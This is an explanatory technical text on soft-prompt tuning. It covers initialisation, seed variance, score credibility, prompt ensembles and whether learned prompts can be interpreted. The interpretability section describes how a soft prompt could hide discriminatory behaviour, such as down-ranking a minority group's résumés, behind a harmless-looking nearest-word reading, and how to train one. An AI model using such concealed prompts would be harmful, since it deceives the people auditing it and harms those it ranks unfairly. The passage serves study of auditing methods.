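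The claim that the starting point stops mattering in large models comes from Lester and colleagues. They trained prompts of 100 vectors on five sizes of T5, starting from random numbers, common words or class labels, with three runs for each combination. On the smaller models, the starting point made a large difference, with class labels doing best and random numbers falling behind. At 11 billion weights, the differences disappeared.

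The class-label start was mostly a common-word start, because most SuperGLUE tasks have two or three labels and the rest of the 100 vectors started as common words.

The largest T5 also tolerated other poor choices. It did well with a single vector, and also without the extra training on text continuation that the smaller models needed. This may be because a more capable model responds correctly to a wider range of prompts, so training can find a good one from almost any starting point.

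Model size is the best explanation within this experiment, because each task had the same training data and number of steps at every size, and none of the models had been trained to follow written instructions. However, Lester and colleagues used the development set both to pick the best checkpoint from each run and to report its score, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

Later work has often repeated the claim without retesting it. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues lists dependence on model size as an open challenge but cites only the T5 study. *A Study of Prompt Tuning on Small Language Models(SLMs)*, a master's thesis by Narkadamilli (2026), tested soft prompts and related methods on models with 14 million to 125 million weights. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 50%, T5 Small scored 45.1% with an ordinary soft prompt and 67.9%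 with fine-tuning.

This fits the claim but cannot confirm it, because the thesis includes no large model for comparison and does not vary the starting point. Training lasted two passes through 2,490 examples, or about 310 steps, compared with 30,000 for Lester and colleagues. Narkadamilli acknowledges that such short training penalises methods that learn slowly. One related method averaged 47.1% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Here again, the results were similar because every run failed.

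*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained soft prompts to make a frozen model rate texts as a particular group of people would. It compared random starts with starts from text, using three seeds for each. Results generally varied less between seeds in larger models. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.015 with either start. For Llama 3.2 1B, it reached 0.09 with a text start when the model rated personalisation, and random starts were highly unstable when it rated bias.

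Which start worked better also depended on the model. Text starts generally worked better for the Llama models, while random numbers did slightly better for Qwen 3.5 9B on every quality it rated. The Llama and Qwen models differ in original training as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

Small models can give consistent results across seeds. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the ART paper reports standard deviations across three seeds of 0.8 to 2.7 points for soft prompts and 0.9 to 1.6 for LoRA on four reading and mathematics tasks. On ToolMind, where ART's own runs differed so much, both methods stayed within 1.6 points.

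Size does not guarantee stability either. Qwen3-VL-8B is nearly as large as the biggest T5, but its results on the image task varied widely between seeds. The same team found training even noisier with Gemma 4 12B, which is larger than both. Instruction training is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability, since the largest T5 was stable without it and these two models were unstable with it.

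The amount of training data fits the pattern better. The least stable results came from training on ten images, 64 sentences, or sets of 50 to 500 examples. With so little data, many prompts can fit the training examples about equally well but behave differently on new inputs, so the starting point and the order of the data help determine which prompt training finds. But the published comparison of starting points for T5 may hide instability on small datasets, because it averages over all eight SuperGLUE tasks, the smallest of which has only 250 training examples.

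The most likely explanation is that a larger model and more data both make the starting point matter less. None of these studies varied model size, the amount of data and instruction training separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes. The result from the largest T5 may not apply to a shop with a 9-billion-weight model and 50 reviews.

### Pretrained and meta-learned starts

If there is too little data to find a good prompt from an arbitrary start, another option is to learn the start from other data. *PPT* (2021), by Gu and colleagues, does this in three steps:

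1. It groups tasks by form. For example, tasks that compare two sentences form one group.
2. For each group, it trains a soft prompt on a related task with the model frozen. For sentence pairs, the related task is to predict whether one sentence follows the other in a real text, which requires no human labels.
3. It uses the trained prompt as the start for any new task in the group.

Pretraining a prompt takes much more computing than ordinary prompt tuning. *Concentrate Attention* puts the data at 10 GB of text and cites an estimate of 25 to 30 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, even for the small model RoBERTa-base. The extra computing may still be worthwhile, because one pretrained prompt can serve many tasks. But a new task may not resemble the pretraining task, and then the starting point is no longer neutral.

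In *Learning a Better Initialization for Soft Prompts via Meta-Learning*, Huang, Qian and Yu (2022) refined PPT by sorting the pretraining data into clusters, treating each cluster as a separate task and using meta-learning to find a starting point that suits all the tasks. They report higher and more stable scores than the best existing method on seven tasks.

Meta-learning looks for the start that works best after training. Let φ be the start and α the learning rate. For each practice task i, the program takes one or more training steps from φ, then measures the loss on other examples from the same task. With one step, the aim is

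$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i L_i^{\text{new}}(\phi_i), \qquad \phi_i = \phi - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\phi)$$

Suppose a prompt is a single number whose best value is 2 for one task and 4 for another, and each training step moves it halfway to the target. After one training step from 0, the prompt is 1 away from the first target or 2 away from the second. After one step from 3, it is 0.5 away from either target, so 3 is the better starting point. Ordinary training on both tasks together would also settle at 3. Meta-learning can give a different starting point when some tasks are easier to adapt to than others.

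*MetaPrompting* (Hou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to BERT and tested it on four collections of news, product reviews and online discussions, with one or five labelled examples per class. With one example per class, P-tuning averaged 67.0% and the meta-learned start averaged 79.6%. But a start learned by pretraining instead of meta-learning reached 78.4%, so meta-learning itself added only 1.2 points. With five examples, it added 0.8 points. These results are weak evidence about frozen models, because Hou and colleagues trained BERT's weights along with the prompt.

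### What makes a score credible

To judge a continuous prompt's score, a reader needs to know how many seeds the researchers used, which starting points they tried and how they chose the run they report.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. In the SST-2 experiment, the standard deviation was 2.65 points. If two methods each have three runs with that spread, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of 1 point 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 110 runs of each method. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Reporting every run's score is more informative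 than reporting an average with a standard deviation.

Studies that compare starting points should specify each one exactly, including the range of the random numbers or the words used. They should also separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the seed, for example by training from several starting points with one fixed data order, and then from one starting point with several data orders.

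Choosing the best of several runs raises the reported score even when the runs differ only by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the spread on SST-2, that is about 4 points, which is more than the gain reported for many new methods.

Selecting on separate data does not fully solve this problem when that data is scarce. For Gemma 4, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tried many settings, including different starting points, and judged them on part of the ten-image training set. The chosen settings beat the frozen model by an average of 11.0 points on those images, but only 0.8 on the test images. On three of the eight datasets, they did worse than the frozen model. The 0.8 is probably too high, because the paper evaluated each choice on the test images twice and kept the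 better score.

On Qwen3-VL, prompts that started from the average of all word embeddings had the lowest held-out loss on every dataset but the worst average detection score of the five starting points. Practitioners who need correct labels should therefore choose among runs by the number of correct labels, not by loss.

The report should also include the frozen model's score without any continuous prompt, since a trained prompt can do worse than none. The shop will use one prompt, not the average of several, so it also needs that prompt's score on reviews that weren't used to train or choose it.

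## Combining several learned prompts

Different training runs for the same task can produce both good and poor continuous prompts. Prompt ensembling uses several of these prompts with one frozen model and combines their answers. To classify a review with five prompts, for example, a program makes five copies of the review, puts a different prompt in front of each and runs the model once on the batch of five. In the simplest version, the program picks the most common label.

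### The cost of five prompts

Storing several learned prompts takes negligible space. A 100-vector prompt for the largest T5 takes up about 1.6 MB, so five take up about 8 MB, compared with 210 GiB for five fine-tuned copies of the model.

Each review takes five times as much computation, although the copies run in one batch. The model has to process the review separately for each prompt, because the prompt comes first and changes what the model computes for every later token. Placing the prompts after the review would avoid most of this repetition in a model that processes text from left to right, but the prompts could no longer affect how the model processes the review.

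### The 2021 experiment

Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on the T5 model with 11 billion weights, then took a majority vote of their answers. The table gives the scores for four of the tasks and for SuperGLUE as a whole. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Task | Questions | Average prompt | Best prompt | Vote of five |
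|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| WiC | 638 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| RTE | 277 | 92.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| COPA | 100 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All eight tasks | | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

The vote matched or beat the best prompt on every task. The average prompt is the fairer comparison, because Lester and colleagues picked the best prompt for each task using the same questions they scored it on. Someone who trains a single prompt should expect the average score, so voting adds about 0.8 points.

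That is a small gain for five times the computation. In the earlier comparison of model sizes, moving from the 3-billion-weight T5 to the 11-billion-weight T5 raised prompt tuning's score by 9.6 points for about four times the computation.

### Why the vote gained so little

Voting works well when voters make different mistakes. WiC has two possible answers, so a vote of five is right when at least three prompts are right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is right with probability

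$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

If five prompts each had a 76.2% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be correct about 91% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly five, four or three prompts are correct (0.257, 0.401 and 0.251). The actual vote reached 77.4%. Of the 638 questions, the average prompt answered about 486 correctly and the vote about 494, while five independent voters would have reached about 580.

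The five prompts mostly failed on the same questions. They shared the frozen model, the training examples, the settings and, in part, the starting point, since every run began with the class labels. If the model's internal vectors don't distinguish two senses of a word, that limits all five prompts. A question with a wrong or disputed official answer would also count against all of them.

Even separate models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Prompts learned for one frozen model all use the same developer's architecture and weights, so their errors may also overlap.

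More prompts would not solve this problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, the error of the group can level off above zero however many models join. A simple version of this model shows where WiC might level off. Suppose a prompt fails when the sum of two bell-shaped random numbers is too high. One is the question's difficulty, which all the prompts share, and the other is the prompt's own noise. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from difficulty, a vote of unlimited size is right with probability

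$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For p = 0.762, this gives 98.8% at ρ = 0.1 and 84% at ρ = 0.5. A ρ of about 0.86 reproduces the 77.4% that five prompts achieved. At that value, unlimited prompts would reach only about 78%.

### Averaging probabilities

Majority voting ignores how confident each prompt is. Suppose three prompts give "negative" probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9 for the same review. "Positive" wins the vote two to one, but the average probability of "negative" is 0.6, so averaging gives "negative". Averaging uses more information, but it lets one overconfident prompt overrule two others. It also works for longer text, where five prompts would rarely produce the same sentence to vote for. The program can average the five sets of next-token probabilities, choose a token and add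 it to all five copies of the text.

Unlike voting, averaging guarantees that the loss of the combined prediction is never higher than the members' average loss. If the right label here is "negative", the three losses average 0.57, and the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.51. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the difference between these two losses the spread and use it to measure how much the members disagree. When all members give the same probabilities, the spread is zero and averaging does not lower the loss, however wrong they are.

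### Learned mixtures

In a mixture, training also decides how much each prompt counts. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, used mixtures to get facts out of frozen models such as BERT. For example, a prompt built around the words "performed until his death in" suits a male singer better than a female painter, so several prompts may cover more people than one. The prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} w_t \; p(y \mid t, x)$$

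where t runs over the soft prompts and the weights w add up to 1. Qin and Eisner trained the weights and the prompts together on the loss of the combined prediction. In this kind of training, each example mostly adjusts the prompts that already give its answer a high probability, so the prompts can specialise. Prompts trained separately for a vote have nothing that pushes them apart.

BERT-large scored 39.4% on a set of encyclopedia facts with about 28 written prompts for each type of fact. Training only the weights that combine the prompts raised this to 40.0%, training only the prompt vectors raised it to 50.7%, and training both raised it to 51.0%, so the learned weights mattered very little.

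Using many prompts helped more when less of each prompt was trainable. When training changed only the input vectors, one prompt scored 45.8% and the mixture 51.0%. When training could also adjust the prompt's vectors at every layer, the scores were 51.1% and 51.6%. Part of the mixture's advantage may therefore have come from its extra trainable parameters. The single prompt also started from a hand-written sentence and the mixture from phrases mined from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using many prompts.

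Training concentrated the weight on some of the prompts. Based on the entropy of the weights, mixtures that started from mined phrases ended up with the equivalent of 12.5 equally weighted prompts out of about 28. Those that started from paraphrases of one sentence ended up with 5.4 out of about 26, and in one case barely more than one. Dropping prompts with almost no weight would save computation. Qin and Eisner also let the weights depend on the input, but this had little effect because the trained model ignored the input when setting the weights.

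Newer methods return to input-dependent weights and use them to avoid running the model several times. *PT-MoE* (2025) uses a small router that averages the embeddings of the input, computes a weight for each soft prompt and merges the prompts into one before the model runs. This takes close to the same compute as a single prompt. But the model gives only one answer, so the method can't take a vote or measure disagreement between prompts.

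### Making the prompts differ

Shared errors limit how much voting helps, so one remedy is to make the members less alike. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five varied prediction heads on one language model gave a better uncertainty signal than fifteen identical ones.

Varying the training data is one way to make the members of an ensemble differ. *POETS* (2026) trains several LoRA heads on a shared model and draws a random count for each example and head, so an example may count twice for one head and not at all for another. The heads differed more with this resampling than without it. The same method would work for soft prompts, though with only 50 reviews each prompt would lose examples it needs.

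*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave a model twelve written prompts, each checking a different aspect of a proof's correctness. Their combined verdict was more accurate than the best single prompt repeated twelve times, even though the researchers chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. One long prompt combining all twelve did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

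In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, each soft prompt for mathematics starts from a text that describes a different strategy, such as writing equations or splitting a problem into cases. During training, a classifier predicts from each solution which prompt produced it, and the prompts receive a small extra reward when it is correct. With Qwen3-4B on a set of 500 competition problems, the extra reward raised the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts from 57.6% to 69.2%. With Qwen3-8B, the share rose only from 66.4% to 67.2%, and in some other tests it fell.

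Adding more prompts had a smaller effect. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, one, two and four prompts scored 83.6%, 85.8% and 86.6% on school mathematics, and 58.6%, 60.0% and 58.4% on the competition problems. These figures apply to tasks where a program can check each attempt and keep a correct one. A shop labelling reviews has no such checker, and in a majority vote three matching wrong answers would outvote the right one.

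Forcing ensemble members apart can also make each of them worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with a penalty for agreement. The spread among members rose at every model size, but their individual losses also rose, which cancelled most of the gain.

The same study suggests that prompts learned on one frozen model are at a disadvantage when combined. When two models shared the first half of their training and then continued separately, the spread between them was about 63% smaller than between fully independent models. When two models continued from the same point, training only LoRA weights produced a quarter to half as much spread as training all the weights. The study did not include soft prompts, but they also share all of the model's original training, and they have far fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

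### Disagreement as a warning

Using several prompts may also help the shop spot uncertain predictions. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains the intuition that if similar prompts lead to very different predictions for the same input, the model must be uncertain. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest at 50–50, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The table shows this measure for two prompts on three invented reviews.

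| Review | "Negative", prompt A | "Negative", prompt B | Average | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It came on Tuesday" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "This kettle is sick" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| "Great, another dead kettle" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first review is unclear, and both prompts give uncertain predictions. On the second, the two prompts give confident but conflicting predictions, so a person should check it. The third is sarcastic, and both prompts give the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Disagreement is zero in this case, as it is for any error shared by all the prompts in the ensemble.

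How useful the warning is depends on how the prompts share their errors, and the WiC score doesn't settle that. Two very different patterns would both give an average of 76.2% and a vote of 77.4%:

| Pattern | Unanimous votes | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts give identical answers to 92% of questions and answer the other 8% independently | 94% | 77% |
| The prompts are always right on half of the questions, and each is independently right 53% of the time on the rest | 53% | 98% |

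In the first pattern, checking the split votes by hand would catch very few errors. In the second, it would catch nearly all of them, but would mean checking almost half of the questions. The shop can tell which pattern it has by counting how often unanimous labels are wrong on held-back reviews.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested models that control robots. Combining a model's predictions over several rephrasings of each instruction brought its stated confidence closer to its success rate in all three groups of tasks, and more rephrasings generally helped. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so agreement among them was often on a mistake.

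### Which errors a vote can remove

A majority vote protects the shop against one bad run. Suppose one of five prompts has learned to label every review "negative". The other four outvote it unless they split two against two, in which case the result is "negative". The shop doesn't need to know which prompt is bad.

An ensemble gives less protection when several of its members are poor. *Shrome at Touché* (2026) averaged the probabilities of four BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, and adding a weaker fifth lowered the score. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If training fails for every seed, as it did for the soft prompts on QNLI, the vote has only failed prompts to combine.

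A vote also can't produce an answer that none of its members gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the members are wrong on a fraction β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, and the vote fell far short of that limit.

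The correlations between pairs of members don't determine β. Suppose three prompts are each wrong half of the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, β is 0. If exactly one is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, β is 25%. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a bell-curve model fitted to their pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the similar calculation for WiC could be too optimistic about votes with more members.

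The shop can easily count the shared failures before it commits to five times the computation. If all five prompts mislabel the same 4 of 100 held-back reviews and the best prompt labels 95 correctly, a vote among them can raise accuracy on those 100 reviews by at most one percentage point.

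## Whether a learned prompt can be read

Testing a prompt on held-back reviews reveals its mistakes only on reviews that somebody has already labelled. A person can also proofread a written prompt and may notice a bad rule before the shop uses it. People could check a continuous prompt the same way if someone could turn its vectors into words that describe what it does.

### Nearest-word reading

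The simplest method, nearest-word reading, treats each vector of a soft prompt as an altered word embedding and prints the token in the vocabulary whose embedding is closest. The resulting text is as long as the prompt. The method does not apply directly to a prefix, because there is no vocabulary of keys and values to compare against.

Which word is closest to a learned vector depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the vector is (2, 1), and the vocabulary contains "good" at (1, 0.5), "great" at (3, 0) and "fine" at (2, 0.2). "Good" is closest by cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the vector. "Great" has the largest dot product, and "fine" has the smallest straight-line distance.

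"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" (2021) lists the five tokens closest, by cosine similarity, to each vector in soft prompts trained for T5. The five tokens formed tight clusters of meaning. One vector's neighbours were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens closest to random vectors from the same space formed no such clusters.

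Class labels were also among the nearest words. When a vector had started as a label, that label was often still nearby after training, possibly because the vector had not moved far. But labels also appeared in prompts that had started from random numbers or common words, usually near several vectors at once, so training must have moved those vectors towards the labels.

The nearest words did not form a readable sentence. In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often had the same nearest words. For the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the nearest words often included "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. These words are a hint about the subject matter, but they don't provide a rule for answering the questions.

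### Prompts that read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether a prompt's reading needs any connection with its task. They hypothesise that it needs none. For any model, any task and any text, they propose that some soft prompt of the same length as the text meets two conditions:

1. Its loss on test data is within a small margin of the loss of the best soft prompt of that length.
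2. Its nearest-word reading is the chosen text.

The text can describe a different task, contradict the real one or be a line of computer code. To find such prompts, they started the vectors at the embeddings of the chosen text t and minimised

$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here ℓ(P) is the usual loss on the task, L is the number of vectors, and the fraction is the average squared distance between the vectors and the words they should resemble. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a large γ keeps the vectors close to their words but lowers accuracy. At the usual γ of 0.01, the penalty is 0.09 for a prompt whose vectors each lie 3 units from their words.

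The team used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For every task and text, the team ran training with three seeds and also trained an unconstrained prompt of the same length for comparison. The table gives averages over the texts. Overlap measures how many words of the reading match the target text, and the last column gives the lost accuracy as a share of the unconstrained score.

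| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained (%) | Accuracy, constrained (%) | Overlap with target text (%) | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 0.6 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 | 2.0 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 | 0.8 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 1.5 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 2.3 |

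An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. So a prompt can classify film reviews almost as well as the best prompt of its length, even though the words nearest to its vectors form an instruction for a different task.

The words that differed sometimes revealed the task. One target for the five-grade task was a sentence ending in "passive sheep", but a trained prompt read "terrible sheep" instead. A prompt meant to read as a line of C++ also contained "terrible", which is one of the five labels. A prompt for sorting news by topic, including sport, contained "Messi", the name of a famous footballer. Other unexpected words, such as "GoPro" in a film-review prompt, had no obvious link to the task.

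The target text also had some effect. Averaged over the five tasks, prompts that read as instructions for other tasks lost about 2.2% of their accuracy, while prompts that read as random sentences lost about 0.6%. Vectors near an instruction may keep some of its influence, which training then has to overcome. Accurate readings gave no advantage, however. When the targets were five accurate descriptions of each task, the loss was 1.6%, about the same as for irrelevant text.

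The hypothesis covers prompts of every length, but the evidence supports it only for longer ones. With only four vectors, the team could not get the overlap above 60% while keeping the accuracy. With 14 or more, the overlap was close to 100%. Larger models also lost less accuracy, from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to 0.2% with the largest (1.5 billion). The team measured this only on SST-2, and the largest model is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

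### Why one reading fits many behaviours

Khashabi and colleagues explain the result partly by how much information is lost when each vector is read as its nearest word. Suppose the embedding of "sheep" is 4 units from the closest other embedding. Any vector less than 2 units from "sheep" is then more than 2 units from every other word, so it reads as "sheep". Every word has such a region around it, containing infinitely many vectors. This proof relies on a true distance, and the dot product isn't one. But with the dot product, multiplying a vector by any positive number leaves its nearest word unchanged, so the set of vectors that read as one word can extend without limit.

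The size of the region matters only if vectors within it can have different effects, and depth explains how they can. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can enlarge a small difference between two prompts. If each of 24 layers enlarged it by half, the difference would grow about 17,000-fold. The GPT-2 result fits this explanation but does not isolate the effect of depth, because the larger versions have longer embeddings as well as more layers.

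Image models provide a more direct test. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings for 40 visual concepts, such as a sombrero or a particular vase, in three models, one each for generating images, detecting objects and classifying images. Each embedding started at that of an existing word, called its anchor, and training could move it only a limited distance. They tested every combination of concept, model, ten anchors and four distance limits, for a total of 4,800 runs.

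Performance stopped improving once the limit reached half the distance from the anchor to its nearest neighbour. The proof uses the same radius, so the anchor is still the nearest word to the embedding. Embeddings near unrelated words did as well as those near the concept's own name.

The team also trained an embedding close to that of "strawberry" to make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a sombrero. When they kept only the early layers of its text encoder, the model drew strawberries, but with all the layers it drew a sombrero. The small displacement at the input therefore grew through the layers until it changed the picture, as the argument from depth predicts.

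### Reading across models

A real word keeps much of its meaning from one model to another, so Trabucco and colleagues tested whether the trained embeddings do too. They used more than 40,000 shared words to fit a linear map from one model's embeddings to another's. Ordinary words held out of the fit worked nearly as well after being mapped to the other model in almost every case.

The trained embeddings mostly did not transfer well between tasks. The best transfer, from classifying images to generating them, kept up to 84% of the performance on one dataset. Embeddings trained to detect objects never kept more than 30%. Embeddings moved from classification to generation produced common objects but missed fine detail. A more flexible, nonlinear map did slightly worse than the linear one.

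The team concludes that trained embeddings resemble adversarial attacks, which are small changes that exploit one model's peculiarities. As a control, they added random noise to ordinary words, and the noisy words still transferred between models. But the noise was small enough for the words to keep their meaning, so this control shows little about shifts that change a model's behaviour. The map could also be accurate for words but inaccurate for the directions that training uses. Either way, the effects of these embeddings were largely specific to one model, which counts against treating them as new words.

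### Nearest words after ordinary training

Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty that no ordinary user would add, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch without one in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors, each to make a model imitate a copy of itself that had been trained further by reinforcement learning. In 22 of 23 comparisons on mathematics, code and computer tasks, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the copy's improvement. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best checkpoints on the test benchmarks.

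In prompts for six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting word as their nearest word after training. For five of the models, the vectors had moved a long way, with a typical cosine similarity to the starting word of 0.25 to 0.34. At a similarity of 0.3, 9% of a vector's squared length lies along its starting word, so reading the vector as that word leaves out the other 91%. The starting word is still the nearest because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have similarities close to zero.

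Training hardly changed the direction of the vectors for the sixth model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (similarity 0.999), but its mathematics prompt still raised its score from 76.5% to 89.7%. Comparing the words nearest to the vectors before and after training would have shown almost no difference.

Reading a soft prompt that started from words therefore mostly recovers those words. The labels that emerged from random starts in T5 are better evidence of learning, but they show only the possible answers, not the rule for choosing between them.

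### What a harmless reading is worth

Khashabi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés. The prompt marks down applicants from a minority group, whether or not the company intended it. To reassure customers, the company publishes the words nearest to the prompt, which describe a fair ranking by qualifications. Customers test it on a few résumés, none from the affected group, and notice no bias. The researchers did not build such a prompt, but their method shows how to make one, by training on the biased rankings and adding the penalty that keeps the prompt close to the harmless text.

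The words nearest to a learned prompt are therefore not evidence of how it behaves, because prompts with the same nearest words can do different things and prompts that do the same thing can have unrelated nearest words. An odd word may still be worth investigating, as "terrible" was. But a reading with no odd words gives no assurance about the prompt's behaviour, especially when the seller of the prompt chose the reading.

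The same argument undermines one way of searching for good written prompts, which is to train vectors for accuracy while rewarding them for having readable nearest words. Training can meet both aims with vectors whose nearest words form a fluent text unrelated to the task. But the experiment tested only one way of translating vectors into text, and Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether a better one exists or whether no text could explain these vectors.

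### Asking the model

Newer methods ask the language model itself to interpret the vectors, since it already responds to them and may be able to describe them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained single new words for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and kept the rest of the model frozen. Each word stood for a kind of answer, such as one that was flattering, wrong or a single sentence long. They then asked the model what each word meant.

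To check its answers, they put the description into the request in place of the trained word and measured the effect. On a scale where 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples, the trained words averaged 92% over seven concepts and the long descriptions averaged 83%. Results varied widely between concepts. For answers that overuse the word "like", the trained word reached 103% and its description 32%.

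A text can also pass this test without making sense to a person. Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The shop could use one as a prompt, but could not tell from reading it what to expect.

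Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had a model describe whole soft prompts in words. They copied the vectors that the model computes at one layer from a soft prompt and inserted them into a second run, after several examples of task descriptions. The model then wrote a description, such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Prompts with higher accuracy gave clearer descriptions.

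Their most useful test concerned shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, some words are misleadingly common in one class. The team asked which features the prompt used and looked for these words in the answers. If a word appeared there, the prompted model tended to predict its class too often for sentences containing it, but on average it showed no such tendency for words that did not appear. This links a reading of the prompt to a specific fault, which nearest-word reading has never done.

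Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most choices of layers produced nonsensical descriptions. They picked the best of the 1,024 possible pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the descriptions with known correct ones, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar prompt would not have.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested readings of a soft prompt against its training data instead of a known answer. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers, so the data never mentioned the animal. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the numbers and asked the model to repeat its instructions. The model often gave a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they sampled many sentences and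 kept those that best predicted the numbers when used as a written prompt.

In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the animal. Seven search methods that did not ask the model to describe a soft prompt never produced text that named the animal. The recovered texts also closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between using no instruction and using the original instruction. A check like this could reveal a hidden preference like the one in the résumé prompt.

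However, the task suited the method because a written sentence had produced the behaviour, so a sentence could describe it. The filter, which fits the text to the data, also accounts for part of the success. In a related test on sycophancy, one recovered prompt included unrelated remarks about carbohydrates, and Hu and colleagues warn that descriptions can contain invented content.

A fluent description may depend little on the learned vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* asked an image model to describe objects with the soft prompt active, then turned the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on average, as high as the best method for searching written prompts. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added 0.3 points on average, although it added 4.1 on aerial images.

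### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. For each of the 539 training tasks in a public collection of language tasks, they trained a 20-vector soft prompt and paired it with the task's written instructions. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the instructions from the vectors. They trained a second translator, for classification only, on 5,500 artificial tasks.

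On 96 new tasks, the team used the translations as prompts and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Soft prompts scored about 0.70 and translations 0.22, or 32% as much. The method of Ramati and colleagues kept 13% of the soft prompts' score. The team used labelled examples to choose the best of ten translations for each task, and without this step the translations scored 0.18.

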